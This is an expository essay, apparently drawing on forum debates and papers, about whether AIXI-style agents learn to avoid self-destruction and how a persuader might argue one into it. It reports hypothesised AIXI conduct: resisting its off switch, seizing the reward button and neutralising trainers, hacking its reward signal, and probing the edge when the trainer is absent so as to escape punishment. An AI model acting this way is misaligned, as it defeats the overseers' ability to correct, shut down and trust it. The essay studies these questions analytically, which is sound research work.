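Xia expects AIXI to notice that its actions achieve little when one of its motors is broken, and to protect its body for that reason. Bensinger objects that AIXI may expect to keep affecting the world in some other way after its body is gone. It might even expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy without a clumsy robot in the way. He compares this to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that destroying the brain completely frees it.

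The comparison shows that such a belief is possible, though not that AIXI would find it likely. Every motor failure it has seen reduced what it could do. A program in which the final failure does the opposite needs extra code for the exception, and AIXI gives longer programs less weight. Even among people, the belief seems to have limited influence on behaviour. V_V pointed out that religious people wear helmets where heavy things might fall, and go to hospital when they are ill.

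AIXI could read about far more deaths in a library than it could observe in any laboratory. To predict the text of accident reports, its programs would need some model of how machines break and people die. Xia comes closest to this case in the dialogue when she remarks that a large enough AIXItl contains, somewhere among its programs, a copy of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl, and asks why it could not use what the copy knows. Bensinger answers that a program gains weight only by predicting percepts better than other programs do. For every program that correctly models AIXI's physical situation, he says, there are simpler ones that have predicted equally well so far but then predict something else.

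In a later comment, he wrote that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis, but not every hypothesis about where in the world it is. After enough reading, it could predict that an anvil will crush the computer in a certain room, and even what the newspaper will print about it. But it can't learn from newspapers whether its own percepts would then stop.

### Twins and lost machines

A commenter, matheist, proposed putting several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, and giving each one a socket through which it could read the others' observations and rewards. Matheist suggested that after some years, the shortest programs that predicted both an agent's own percepts and its neighbours' would compute all of them in the same way. Somebody would then drop an anvil on one machine, and the others would plug in and read garbage. Each should conclude that an anvil would do the same to it.

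The commenter cromulented objected to an earlier version of the idea on the grounds that destroying one twin doesn't stop the other twin's percepts. The survivor receives another input, no different in kind from the rest. An AIXItl also can't hold a complete model of its twin, because AIXItl lies outside its own hypothesis class. For full AIXIs, the difficulty extends to the convergence theorem, which assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing a second AIXI may not be among them.

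The first of cromulented's objections applies to people too, since going to a funeral doesn't interrupt anyone's senses. The second rules out exact prediction, but matheist's argument needs only a rough description that fits both machines. A program can predict that a flattened processor will produce garbage without simulating every calculation in it. On this point matheist seems to have the better case, but the experiment has another weakness, because the survivors learn from whatever comes out of the broken machine's socket. If the socket sticks at the voltage that signals maximum reward, they will see destruction followed by maximum reward.

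itaibn0 imagined an agent that runs on several machines with shared data, so it can lose some of them and learn from the loss. Suppose it has one machine in each of five cities and earns a reward of 0.2 per step for the work each machine does. After it loses three machines, its reward has fallen from 1 to 0.4. The simplest rule that fits is 0.2 times the number of working machines, which predicts a reward of 0 after the last one is lost. Bensinger had answered Xia's countdown by saying that an agent's life looks nothing like one, but this agent's reward does count down as it loses machines.

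Another commenter, lmm, asked why the agent would care. In lmm's version, the agent discovers that destroying a certain building in New York blacks out its view of the city and stops its effectors there, while other evidence shows that the city carries on as normal. lmm said this doesn't imply that the agent's goals will suffer, and doubted that the agent could treat its own machine any differently from a helpful ally. itaibn0 replied that if losing machines had no downside for the agent, even an agent that understood its physical situation would have no reason to mind. The agent also has finer control over its own machines than it usually has over an ally, because their actions follow its output signal.

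This answers lmm as long as the rewards depend on the machines, as they do in the five-city example. A harder problem is that each machine may hold a complete copy of the computation. The agent would then have lost its sensors and actuators in four cities without its computation stopping, and the fifth loss would be the first to stop it. The scenario also leaves out severed communication cables, which would split the agent into several. In that case, itaibn0 said, it was less clear whether the agent could learn to behave sensibly.

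### Why more exploration is no cure

An agent could distinguish Fatal from Paradise by pulling the release, and some learning agents are certain to pull it eventually. Cohen and colleagues study asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, the value of such an agent's policy converges, with probability 1, to the best value still attainable. Because this standard applies from the agent's current situation, an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no other policy would do better from there.

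Their theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, such as one that yields near-maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, any event that an asymptotically optimal agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it, each with at least some fixed chance of success. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The second outcome counts as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to become unable to destroy itself. The theorem doesn't depend on any particular definition of destruction. A weaker version covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

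The proof uses a hypothesis very like Paradise. Suppose the agent pulls a dangerous lever nine times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until the tenth pull, then pays the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes that pull, it receives the same percepts and behaves the same way in both environments. But the best policy in the imagined environment is to pull the lever and collect the maximum. The agent keeps falling short of that by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero, because the true environment contains no heaven, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of pulls and any computable plan, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often.

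If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 tries is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. The theorem doesn't give a time by which the agent will be destroyed, so an agent that runs for only a limited time may survive. Cohen and colleagues note that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents are also eventually destroyed even when the true environment does contain a heaven.

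AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it explores only when it expects to gain by doing so. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of one half that the date never comes. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. On the first step, trying action 1 once and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so some exploration is worthwhile. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying action 1.

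Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too great, but this doesn't guarantee that it will leave the anvil alone. In the laboratory example, AIXI refuses to pull the release when Fatal has eight times the weight of Paradise, but pulls it at the first opportunity when the weights are reversed. An agent that is reluctant to explore keeps whatever belief it already had about the anvil, true or not.

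They also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and the probability of a handover falls to zero over time. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and, averaged over 20 runs, earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalised badly. Mentee can't learn what the anvil does by watching a mentor who never touches the release.

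### Children and growing up

According to Cohen and colleagues, parents likewise spend years trying to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, which means that the child can recover from almost any mistake. They accept the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. By the time the child leaves home, her beliefs should be accurate enough for her to recognise every danger she must not investigate. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

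An adult who refuses to jump to his death has never experienced dying, just as AIXI has never experienced being destroyed by an anvil. If the lack of direct evidence were enough to make an agent drop anvils on itself, people would do it too. Cyan remarked that his own children had needed watching to keep them from this kind of mistake, which suggests that AIXI's problem might be ordinary inexperience.

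Bensinger separates two reasons why an agent might drop an anvil on its head. A newborn might do it because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, which more data would fix. A Cartesian agent might do it because its prior is biased, and he doubts that more data would correct the bias, so he asks whether AIXI ever grows up. When Zarncke suggested that humans understand death no better than AIXI does, Bensinger replied that, if so, adults would routinely drop literal anvils on their heads. The commenter Houshalter disputed the comparison. He thought AIXI wouldn't necessarily drop the anvil but would merely fail to believe that its percepts could end, and that most people believe much the same about themselves.

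V_V suggested that people learn about fatal dangers through innate priors and tutoring, and that something similar might in principle work for AIXI. Tutoring can show AIXI crushed robots and accident reports. But children inherit their caution from ancestors who lived long enough to reproduce, while many reckless people died before they could. AIXI's starting weights come from program lengths, so no earlier agent's death has influenced them.

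## What an argument is to AIXI and when it would work

From long experience, AIXI has some estimate of what happens after the anvil drops, and a persuader has to change that estimate by talking. AIXI receives his words only as observations, and Hutter's definition includes no step where the agent finds a sentence convincing and adopts its conclusion. A speech works only if it changes which action has the highest expected reward.

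A speech can change AIXI's beliefs because some programs predict it better than others. Suppose the persuader would make a certain speech with probability 0.9 if his claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. Hearing it then triples the odds that the claim is true. If he is a practised liar who would make the same speech either way, the odds don't change. Eloquence by itself doesn't raise the odds, and it could even lower them if AIXI had noticed that swindlers are more eloquent than engineers.

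An argument can also show a person a consequence of something he already knew, but it can't do this for AIXI. AIXI's formula takes every program into account exactly, so its forecasts already reflect everything its history implies about future percepts. If a persuader recites a proof that uses only facts AIXI has seen, AIXI learns only that he chose to recite it. AIXItl might benefit from the proof because its programs have limited time. If someone told it the prime factors of a huge number, a program could check them with a quick multiplication even if it could never have found them in the time allowed.

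A plea that AIXI's destruction would save people can still work if AIXI expects a reward for saving them. If the trainers have rewarded every past rescue, AIXI's shortest programs may predict that reward follows any rescue, including one that destroys the machine. AIXI would then sacrifice itself for a reward it never receives. Trainers might get V_V's spaceship pilot to ram the asteroid in this way, but only because the pilot would wrongly expect a reward.

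### The condition for yielding

A simple model shows how good the persuader's case has to be. The model and its numbers are illustrations, not results from the literature. Dividing each total of future reward by the largest total possible before the horizon puts all values on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $v$ be the value of living on, and suppose that destruction brings a value of $w$ with probability $p$ and otherwise brings 0. AIXI yields when

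$$p\,w > v.$$

If life is worth 0.8 to an agent and the persuader promises the maximum, $w = 1$, the agent yields only if it thinks the promise is more than 80% likely to be true. If he promises 0.75, it refuses even when it is certain that he is telling the truth. An agent whose life is worth 0.02 yields to a promise of the maximum if it thinks the promise is more than 2% likely to be true, so it would drop the anvil even if it were 97% sure that the persuader was lying.

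The value of living on includes the option of yielding later, so AIXI can gain by waiting. Suppose an agent has a hundred steps left, life is worth 0.8, and it gives the promise of the maximum a probability of 85%. Yielding now is worth 0.85. Waiting one step and then yielding is worth 0.8495, a loss of only 0.0005. If one more step of questioning would reveal for certain whether the promise was true, waiting would be worth about 0.97, because the agent could yield to a true promise and reject a false one. A persuader therefore does better if he sets a deadline, or if AIXI could learn nothing relevant to his claim by waiting.

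### Threats and bribes

A persuader can also try to make living on look worse, for example by threatening to cut off AIXI's rewards unless it destroys itself. If rewards are never negative, the worst he can do is reduce $v$ to 0. If AIXI expects destruction to bring 0 as well, the threat produces at most a tie, and the formula doesn't specify which of two equally good actions to take. A threat alone can therefore make destruction the better choice only if rewards can be negative.

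However, AIXI never expects exactly 0 from destruction, because some of its surviving programs predict rewards after the anvil. Suppose these programs predict the maximum reward and are ten bits longer than the ones that predict zero. Their combined probability is about one in a thousand, so destruction is worth about 0.001. A threat that lowered $v$ from 0.8 to 0.0005 would succeed, even if the persuader never mentioned an afterlife. But he would need almost complete control over AIXI's rewards, and AIXI would have to believe that he would use that control for as long as AIXI survived.

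Bribes can be much smaller when AIXI believes it is nearly indestructible. Suppose AIXI values its life at 0.8 and assigns a 1% chance to losing all of that value if the anvil falls. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If someone gives it a reward of 0.01 in advance to pull the release, AIXI pulls it because the bribe exceeds the expected loss.

AIXI's confidence may also be badly mistaken. The agent in the earlier example survived fifty steps at a true risk of 10% per step, and its estimate of the risk fell to about 0.05%. If life is worth 0.8, it expects to lose only 0.0004 by taking the risk once more, so it would accept a bribe of 0.001. Its real expected loss is 0.08, 80 times the bribe.

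### A persuader who has always told the truth

Suppose a persuader has talked to AIXI for years, and every statement AIXI could check has turned out true. He now says that AIXI will receive the maximum reward if it releases the anvil.

His record counts heavily against some hypotheses. A program in which he lies at random 1% of the time gives a run of 1,000 true statements a probability of about 0.004%, so it has lost nearly all its weight relative to a program in which he never lies. But a program in which he tells the truth until this request and then lies fits the record as well as one in which he never lies, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the exception takes 10 bits, the odds in favour of honesty are $2^{10}$ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, whether he has made a thousand true statements or a million.

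A comment on the forum essay *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* describes training AIXI as making its memory begin with a carefully constructed string, which amounts to replacing its prior with the same prior conditioned on that string. A persuader with years of access writes part of the string himself, and he can choose true statements that make his final statement look reliable.

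The odds of 1,024 to 1 cover only the man's honesty, but for his promise to be true, the world must also reward AIXI after the anvil falls. If honesty were enough, the promise would have a probability of 99.9%, which would persuade even an agent whose life is worth 0.8. Suppose, though, that a program needs ten extra bits for the reward too. AIXI then compares an honest man in a world where the anvil leads to reward with a one-time liar in a world where it leads to nothing. Each hypothesis needs ten extra bits, so the odds are even. The agent whose life is worth 0.8 refuses, while the one whose life is worth 0.02 accepts. David Hume argued similarly in the eighteenth century that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony's falsehood would be more miraculous still.

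The persuader may also be sincere but wrong. His record shows that he knows about locked doors and tomorrow's weather, but nobody has checked what AIXI perceives after its hardware is gone. If a program needs only three bits to make him honestly mistaken about this, that hypothesis has 128 times the weight of each of the other two. The probability that the promise is true falls to about 0.8%, and both agents refuse. An honest record helps the persuader far more when the claim concerns something he could know, such as whether the trainers will pay a bribe.

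Seeing other long cons makes AIXI more suspicious because the exception then takes fewer bits to describe. Suppose AIXI has watched twenty people build up perfect records and then make one high-stakes request, and five of them were swindlers. A program that treats such people alike now gives a con a probability of about 25%. The odds that this persuader is honest fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Even if his honesty guaranteed the reward, the reward would have a probability of only 75%, so the agent whose life is worth 0.8 would refuse. If we ignore honest mistakes and the reward still needs its ten extra bits, its probability drops from one half to about 0.3%.

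AIXI would need to have seen those swindlers exposed. It can discover that a man lied about money or a locked door, but no victim survives to report a lie about what happens after the anvil falls. News reports of a fraud like the one Zarncke recalled could still help, if they showed that the man who received the money knew nothing about the lives of the people who had supposedly woken up in his body. AIXI's programs must also extend this pattern to the person now speaking. A program in which everyone cheats except this man fits the same history, but it needs extra bits to make him the exception.

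### A better life, no change, or a copy

Zarncke's fraudster promised a better existence, but AIXI might arrive at such an idea without help. In Bensinger's dialogue, an AIXI that has learned about its hardware might come to think of itself as an immortal lump trapped inside it, and expect to fly once the body no longer weighs it down. He also imagines an AIXI that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and jumps to find out.

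A persuader can make a detailed promise much more probable by stating it. Suppose his description of the next life takes 500 bits. Before he speaks, a program that produces exactly this future needs those 500 bits in addition to everything else, so its weight is negligible. After he speaks, every program that fits the history must already generate the 500 bits, because they are in his speech. A program in which the description comes true then needs only a short addition that turns the words into percepts. If the addition takes ten bits, the probability of this future rises from about $2^{-500}$ to about one in a thousand, which is still too low to persuade an agent whose life is worth 0.02.

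The persuader might instead say that nothing will change. This argument requires more confidence than the promise of paradise. If life after the anvil has the same value as life before it, then $w = v$ and the condition becomes $p > 1$, which is impossible. The slightest doubt is enough for AIXI to refuse. If the persuader also promises an extra reward of 0.01 afterwards, an agent whose life is worth 0.8 has $w = 0.81$ and yields if $p$ is above about 98.8%. The argument works best on an agent that has often come close to destruction and seen its percepts continue.

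Temporary shutdowns could give AIXI that kind of confidence. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* considers an off switch that stops the agent for an hour. AIXI could model the switch as a button that makes the universe jump forward an hour, and it would probably try to keep people from pressing it, because it loses an hour of influence. After a hundred such jumps, a persuader can present the anvil as another one. Every shutdown in AIXI's history ended with new percepts, because AIXI would have no history after a permanent shutdown. Whether AIXI believes the persuader depends on how similarly its best programs treat the switch and the anvil.

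The third plea is that a copy will continue. Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) describes a dying patient in 2048 who has signed a contract with a company called AfterMath. Shortly after the patient dies, neuroscientists will scan the body, destroying it, and a few days later a computer will run the patient in a simulated world. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a former physicist, calls this a non-question. He thinks the only facts to know are that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later.

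Müller, a physicist, objects that this gives the patient no guidance, though he accepts that no outside test could settle the matter. The simulated person will claim to have woken from the deathbed even if the patient has died and been replaced by a duplicate with false memories. Scanning thousands of people and asking them afterwards would therefore provide no evidence of whether the patients had survived, because the answers would be the same either way.

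His own theory treats "what will probably happen to me next?" as more fundamental than any question about the outside world. It identifies an agent with the information that makes up its present state. A universal method of induction, Solomonoff's in Müller's simplest model, determines the probability of each possible next state. An updated version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), gives the patient a probabilistic answer that depends on the structure of the patient's "self" and of the simulation. It also claims that shutting down a simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected if nothing from outside has been entering it. Müller presents all this as a law of nature and explicitly denies that it merely describes an agent's beliefs.

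AIXI would gain little from a persuader quoting this theory as proof that destruction is harmless. It already predicts by Solomonoff induction, so its forecasts would be much the same whether or not nature followed Müller's law. The theory implies that those forecasts are roughly right, including a forecast of endless zeros if AIXI's history supports one. It does rule out a complete end, because in Müller's account every state leads to another, and nothing in it corresponds to the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. But it doesn't guarantee that later states will be well rewarded.

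As with the crushed memory register described earlier, any of AIXI's programs that simulates the laboratory would need a rule for where AIXI's percepts come from after the scan. One rule reads them from the original machine, and another reads them from whichever machine continues the computation. The two rules give the same percepts until the first transfer. If the transfer works, the copy's history contains all the original's percepts followed by new ones from the new machine, and Bayes' rule eliminates the program that still reads from the original. Every working copy therefore believes that transfers work, just as every simulated patient claims to have woken up.

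A persuader who had already moved AIXI between machines five times would have a strong case for a sixth move. He could then scan AIXI, destroy the original and never switch on the copy. AIXI would judge his promise to run the copy as it would any other factual claim, using both his record and its own experience of long cons. Even if the copy would have exactly the same life, AIXI would gain nothing by agreeing, so he would have to offer something extra.

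He couldn't do much better by offering a million copies. A program that follows one of them has to specify which one, which takes about 20 bits. Each copy then has about a millionth of the weight a single copy would have, so together they have about the same weight as one copy. In Müller's theory, too, the agent's prospects depend on what induction predicts from its present state, however many copies of that state exist.

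### Pascal's mugging

If AIXI resists a promise because it is unlikely to be kept, a persuader may try a larger promise. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. You're almost certain he's lying, but he can keep increasing the benefit until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to wager on God.

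The universal prior would be vulnerable to this if rewards had no upper limit. A short program can specify a huge number, so the size of a promised reward can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Suppose a persuader promises $10^{100}$ units of reward, and the programs that deliver it are 40 bits longer than the ones that don't. Their probability is about $10^{-12}$, which still leaves an expected reward of about $10^{88}$. That is more than any ordinary life would provide, and the next persuader could promise more.

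Punishments without a limit cause the same trouble. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia suggests making them grow towards infinity as AIXI nears the edge of a cliff. Bensinger objects that this would make AIXI vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, so Xia proposes a very large but bounded punishment instead. Bensinger replies that it might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn before its horizon. That would keep AIXI from jumping even if it suspected a large reward at the bottom, but avoiding the punishment might then dominate everything it did.

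The stranger's basic method fails when total reward is bounded. On the scale from 0 to 1, a promise with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept is worth at most a trillionth, whatever it offers. An agent whose life is worth 0.8 would refuse it, as would one whose life is worth only 0.02.

But bounded rewards don't protect an agent that assigns a very low probability to its own destruction. Suppose AIXI's life is worth 0.8 and it assigns a one in 10,000 chance that the anvil will destroy it. The expected loss is 0.00008. If it also assigns a one in 1,000 chance that the anvil will raise the value of its life to 1, the expected gain is 0.0002, so it pulls the release even though it considers the promised gain very unlikely.

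A long horizon creates another weakness, because even when the reward per step is limited, a persuader can promise a great many steps. Suppose the designers set the horizon a million steps away, and AIXI expects to earn 0.8 per step until its machine wears out after 1,000 steps. It expects 800 out of a possible million, so $v$ is 0.0008. If the persuader promises the maximum reward at every step until the horizon, AIXI yields even if it sees only a one in a thousand chance that he will deliver. An AIXI that expected its machine to last would have a much higher $v$, but that confidence would make it easier to bribe.

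Discounting greatly reduces the appeal of a long afterlife. If each step's reward counts 0.999 times as much as the previous step's, most of the possible value lies in the next few thousand steps. The same 1,000 steps of work are then worth about 0.51 on the scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI gives in only if it assigns the promise a better than even chance of being true.

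## Teaching self-preservation with rewards and warnings

By the time someone tries to talk AIXI into destroying itself, its trainers have had years to shape what it expects. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that the right experience might make the agent act as if it valued its own survival, even though it could never represent itself as part of the world. He proposed two ways to do this, one using an off switch and the other using a person who controls the rewards.

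### The off switch as a jump in time

In 2011 Armstrong imagined an AIXI whose goal was to have as many "Grues" as possible. A Grue is an arbitrary object that the agent can create or destroy with one bit of its output. The agent can see the number of Grues and the time. Pressing a power button turns it off for one step. As with the hour-long shutdown described earlier, the agent experiences only a jump in the clock, from $n$ to $n+2$.

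Whether the agent loses anything depends on what happens during the jump. If it values only the Grues it can observe and none disappear, it loses nothing. In a more realistic world, some Grues decay or get stolen while nobody guards them, so the agent finds fewer after each press and learns to keep people away from the button. If power surges and knocks also switch it off, it may learn to guard against those too.

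One commenter objected that AIXI can't care about Grues or skipped time, because it cares only about the numbers in its reward channel. Armstrong's idea still works if the trainers tie the rewards to something that decays. Suppose AIXI receives 0.8 per step for tending a greenhouse, and after every pause the wilted plants hold the reward at 0.5 for four steps. Each pause then reduces AIXI's total reward by 1.2, so it has a reason to avoid pauses. The pause itself doesn't reduce the total, because the formula adds up rewards over the agent's own steps. If the staff look after the greenhouse so well that the reward is higher after a pause, AIXI will try to get itself switched off. A persuader could therefore weaken this caution by promising to find a good caretaker.

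Armstrong thought practice would not teach AIXI to resist every kind of interference. If a button reversed its decisions and made it output the bit that destroys a Grue, it would later see that it sent that bit and a Grue disappeared, which is how its world has always worked. It also can't learn directly that erasing its memory is bad, because the erasure removes the lesson too. It might learn indirectly to protect its memory if some erasures fail and leave it with false memories that lead to bad results.

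### A trainer who lowers the reward near danger

Armstrong's *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* (2014), his second proposal, puts a person in charge of the reward channel. The trainer lowers the reward whenever something dangerous approaches AIXI. The more kinds of threat AIXI meets, the more its plans should resemble self-defence. A robot could also stand by to repair minor damage, and the trainer could reward AIXI for leaving the robot intact, improving it or building more like it. AIXI might then come to value its own repair without having any model of itself.

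Armstrong claimed only that this might work, and he allowed that it could require a trainer of "unfeasibly large intelligence". He also suggested that natural selection among many slightly random AIXIs could do some of the training. That could give AIXI something like the caution that children inherit.

Xia defends a similar plan in Bensinger's dialogue. The trainer punishes AIXI a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and rewards it for each step it takes away from the rim of a volcano. Xia says AIXI doesn't need to understand that something is death, as long as it expects no reward from it. Bensinger replies that this may work for an agent that can stay away from cliffs, but not for one that has to rescue climbers at the edge, where a single wrong movement could destroy it.

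Bensinger's earlier objection, that AIXI would learn only what people think is deadly, applies here too. If a threat is too unusual for the trainer to notice, AIXI may correctly predict that no punishment will follow and take no precautions. A commenter on *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* made the same point and received the reply "Very valid point." The commenter argued that AIXI might learn that it is bad for a human to sense danger, because that rule would predict its rewards better than one about danger itself. It could then remove the human's fear and start experimenting with nuclear weapons.

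A persuader can exploit this by choosing a method the trainers never punished. If nobody has ever lowered AIXI's reward for typing a command, he can ask it to type one that wipes the disks it runs on. AIXI may still refuse because of something it has read, but its punishments have given it no reason to. The trainers' best defence is to punish AIXI for approaching many kinds of damage, including kinds that make no noise and break nothing visible, because it generalises well from examples that have something in common.

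### Brief punishments and permanent loss

Bensinger next objects that the trainer teaches AIXI to avoid small punishments that soon end, while destruction is permanent. Suppose each punishment lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.2 for ten steps, a total loss of 6. The persuader promises that after the anvil falls and the usual punishment ends, AIXI will receive 1 per step instead of 0.8 for a hundred steps. If the promise is true, the higher reward adds 20. If AIXI expects its usual rewards to resume after the punishment even if the promise is false, it will accept when it thinks the promise is more than 30% likely to be true.

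An agent that expected to lose all its reward if the promise was false would be much harder to persuade. By the earlier condition for yielding, it would yield only if it thought the promise was more than 80% likely to be true. But the persuader can truthfully point out that no punishment has ever lasted more than ten steps.

The very large punishment Xia proposed earlier would fix this, but the trainers would have to make AIXI expect it without ever carrying it out. Xia suggests putting AIXI in a simulation of hell when it is first switched on. AIXI might then conclude that these awful experiences came before its body existed, and that it will return to them if its body is destroyed.

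Bensinger doubts that the false belief would affect only the behavior the trainers wanted to change. The fear of hell might spread and scare AIXI away from harmless activities. If it didn't spread, AIXI might learn through its ordinary investigations that people had temporarily put it in a hell chamber and that this had nothing to do with anvils. Xia says that a Solomonoff inductor would test any false beliefs and discard them. Bensinger answers that hell was supposed to be too frightening to test. Under Xia's plan, an honest persuader could also easily weaken AIXI's fear by showing it the chamber.

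### When nobody is watching

AIXI may also notice that the trainer's hands move towards the punishment button just before each punishment. Its experience then fits two rules: either the cliff edge lowers the reward, or the trainer lowers the reward when AIXI is near the edge. Both rules make the same predictions while she is there, so AIXI has a reason to test them when she is away. Bensinger expects it to find that it can then approach the edge without punishment. He says Xia's plan relies on a human being able to trick an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that wouldn't happen.

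A persuader could tell AIXI that nobody is watching. If this is true, AIXI can confirm it by taking a few steps towards the edge. The first unpunished step is evidence against the rule that the edge itself lowers the reward, and it also improves the persuader's record for honesty. The persuader can therefore remove the caution AIXI learned from the trainer's punishments without lying. AIXI will still have whatever it learned from crushed robots and accident reports, because that evidence doesn't depend on the trainer.

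The trainers could make the test less informative by hiding. Suppose AIXI can't tell whether anyone is at the button, and someone is there one time in five. A punishment of 6 then means an expected loss of 1.2, which is enough to keep AIXI from the edge unless it expects to gain more than that there. Hiding also makes the persuader's statement hard for AIXI to check, so the statement's effect depends on his record.

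The punishments might also turn AIXI against the trainer. Bensinger thinks that, given enough time, it would realise that its best policy is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. The anonymous specialist quoted earlier agrees that AIXI might learn to hack its reward signal. That would endanger the trainers but make the persuader's job harder. If AIXI could give itself the maximum reward for as long as its hardware lasted, and expected to lose that reward if the hardware broke, the persuader could offer it almost nothing better.

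### Pain

Engineers could put damage sensors in AIXI's robot body that automatically lower its reward, a form of pain that would work even when nobody is watching. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue argued that pain is good enough to keep most people from suicidally stupid acts, and asked why AIXI would need anything better. Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving or drinking too much. He said that when people don't reason about death in the abstract, they depend on what evolution has given them, while a Cartesian agent would need a great deal of human supervision instead.

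A commenter on Wyeth's proposal cited people born unable to feel pain to challenge the idea that humans avoid the anvil through understanding alone. He said such people may poke themselves in the eye to get a reaction and go blind, or jump off a roof to impress their friends and die. Others walk on a damaged foot until the sores turn septic. These cases suggest understanding often isn't enough without pain. They don't show how many people without pain learn to be careful, or how an agent that cared only about future reward would behave.

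Wyeth agreed that giving AIXI something like pain would be wise but didn't think it was essential. Engineers could instead protect a young agent until it knew enough to look after its own hardware. He expected a sufficiently smart and single-minded agent to avoid injuries like these even without pain sensors. Another commenter thought explaining to AIXI which object was its body could be hard. Wyeth answered that nobody would have to explain it, because the engineers choose where to put the sensors. AIXI would receive the low rewards from the start and gradually learn what caused them.

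Pain could also teach AIXI to avoid lasting damage, which a trainer's brief punishments don't do. Suppose a broken part keeps the reward low until Armstrong's robot repairs it. After many injuries, AIXI's experience would fit a simple rule that the reward stays low as long as the damage lasts. If AIXI has also seen that nobody repairs flattened machines, it would predict from this rule that a direct hit from the anvil would lower its reward permanently. This prediction might be wrong, because the anvil would also crush the sensors, but it would give AIXI a good reason to refuse.

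A persuader could respond by offering to disconnect the sensors first. AIXI could check this by bumping its arm against a wall and seeing whether the reward fell. The persuader could also choose damage that the sensors don't detect, such as wiping a disk. Wyeth allows that AIXI as usually defined may well fail to protect its "brain". He thinks it would then probably destroy itself eventually, if it became powerful enough to plan around its pain signals. This is one reason he suggested redefining how AIXI treats its own past actions.

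### Pessimistic agents

The anonymous specialist thought that training AIXI might be easier than raising a teenager, because AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational. Trainers could use very bad rewards, and even deception, to steer it away from dangerous experiments until its view of the world had settled, but the specialist warned that keeping this up over long periods might be very hard in practice. An "optimistic" variant, which explores more, would be much harder to control. The specialist suggested reversing the optimism to get a pessimistic AIXI, which might be very easy to control and still capable, though it would need a little pushing to do anything.

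Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out an agent of this kind. It starts with a prior over possible worlds and updates it by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does. At each step it ranks the environments by their current weight and goes down the list until the total exceeds a fixed fraction $\beta$. It then judges every plan by the worst result that any environment in this set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, predicts for it, and picks the plan whose worst result is best:

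$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward from following policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. In the earlier laboratory example, AIXI pulled the release when Paradise had eight times the weight of Fatal, or about 89% of the total. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the pessimistic agent must also include Fatal. Pulling the release is then worth 0 in the worst case, while safe work is still worth 6, so the agent leaves the release alone. If $\beta$ is 0.8, Paradise alone has enough weight, and the agent pulls the release.

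Because such an agent rarely tries anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, as in the earlier Mentee design. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that environment. If this exceeds the value of the agent's own pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, the agent hands control to the mentor for that step. It also does so when every plan has a worst result of 0.

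Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, like Mentee, eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and almost stops handing over control. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

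### A guarantee against unprecedented acts

Their main safety result covers any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent pulling the release. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof uses a doomed twin of the true environment $\mu$, written $\mu_E$, which is identical until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's starting weight, then

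$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

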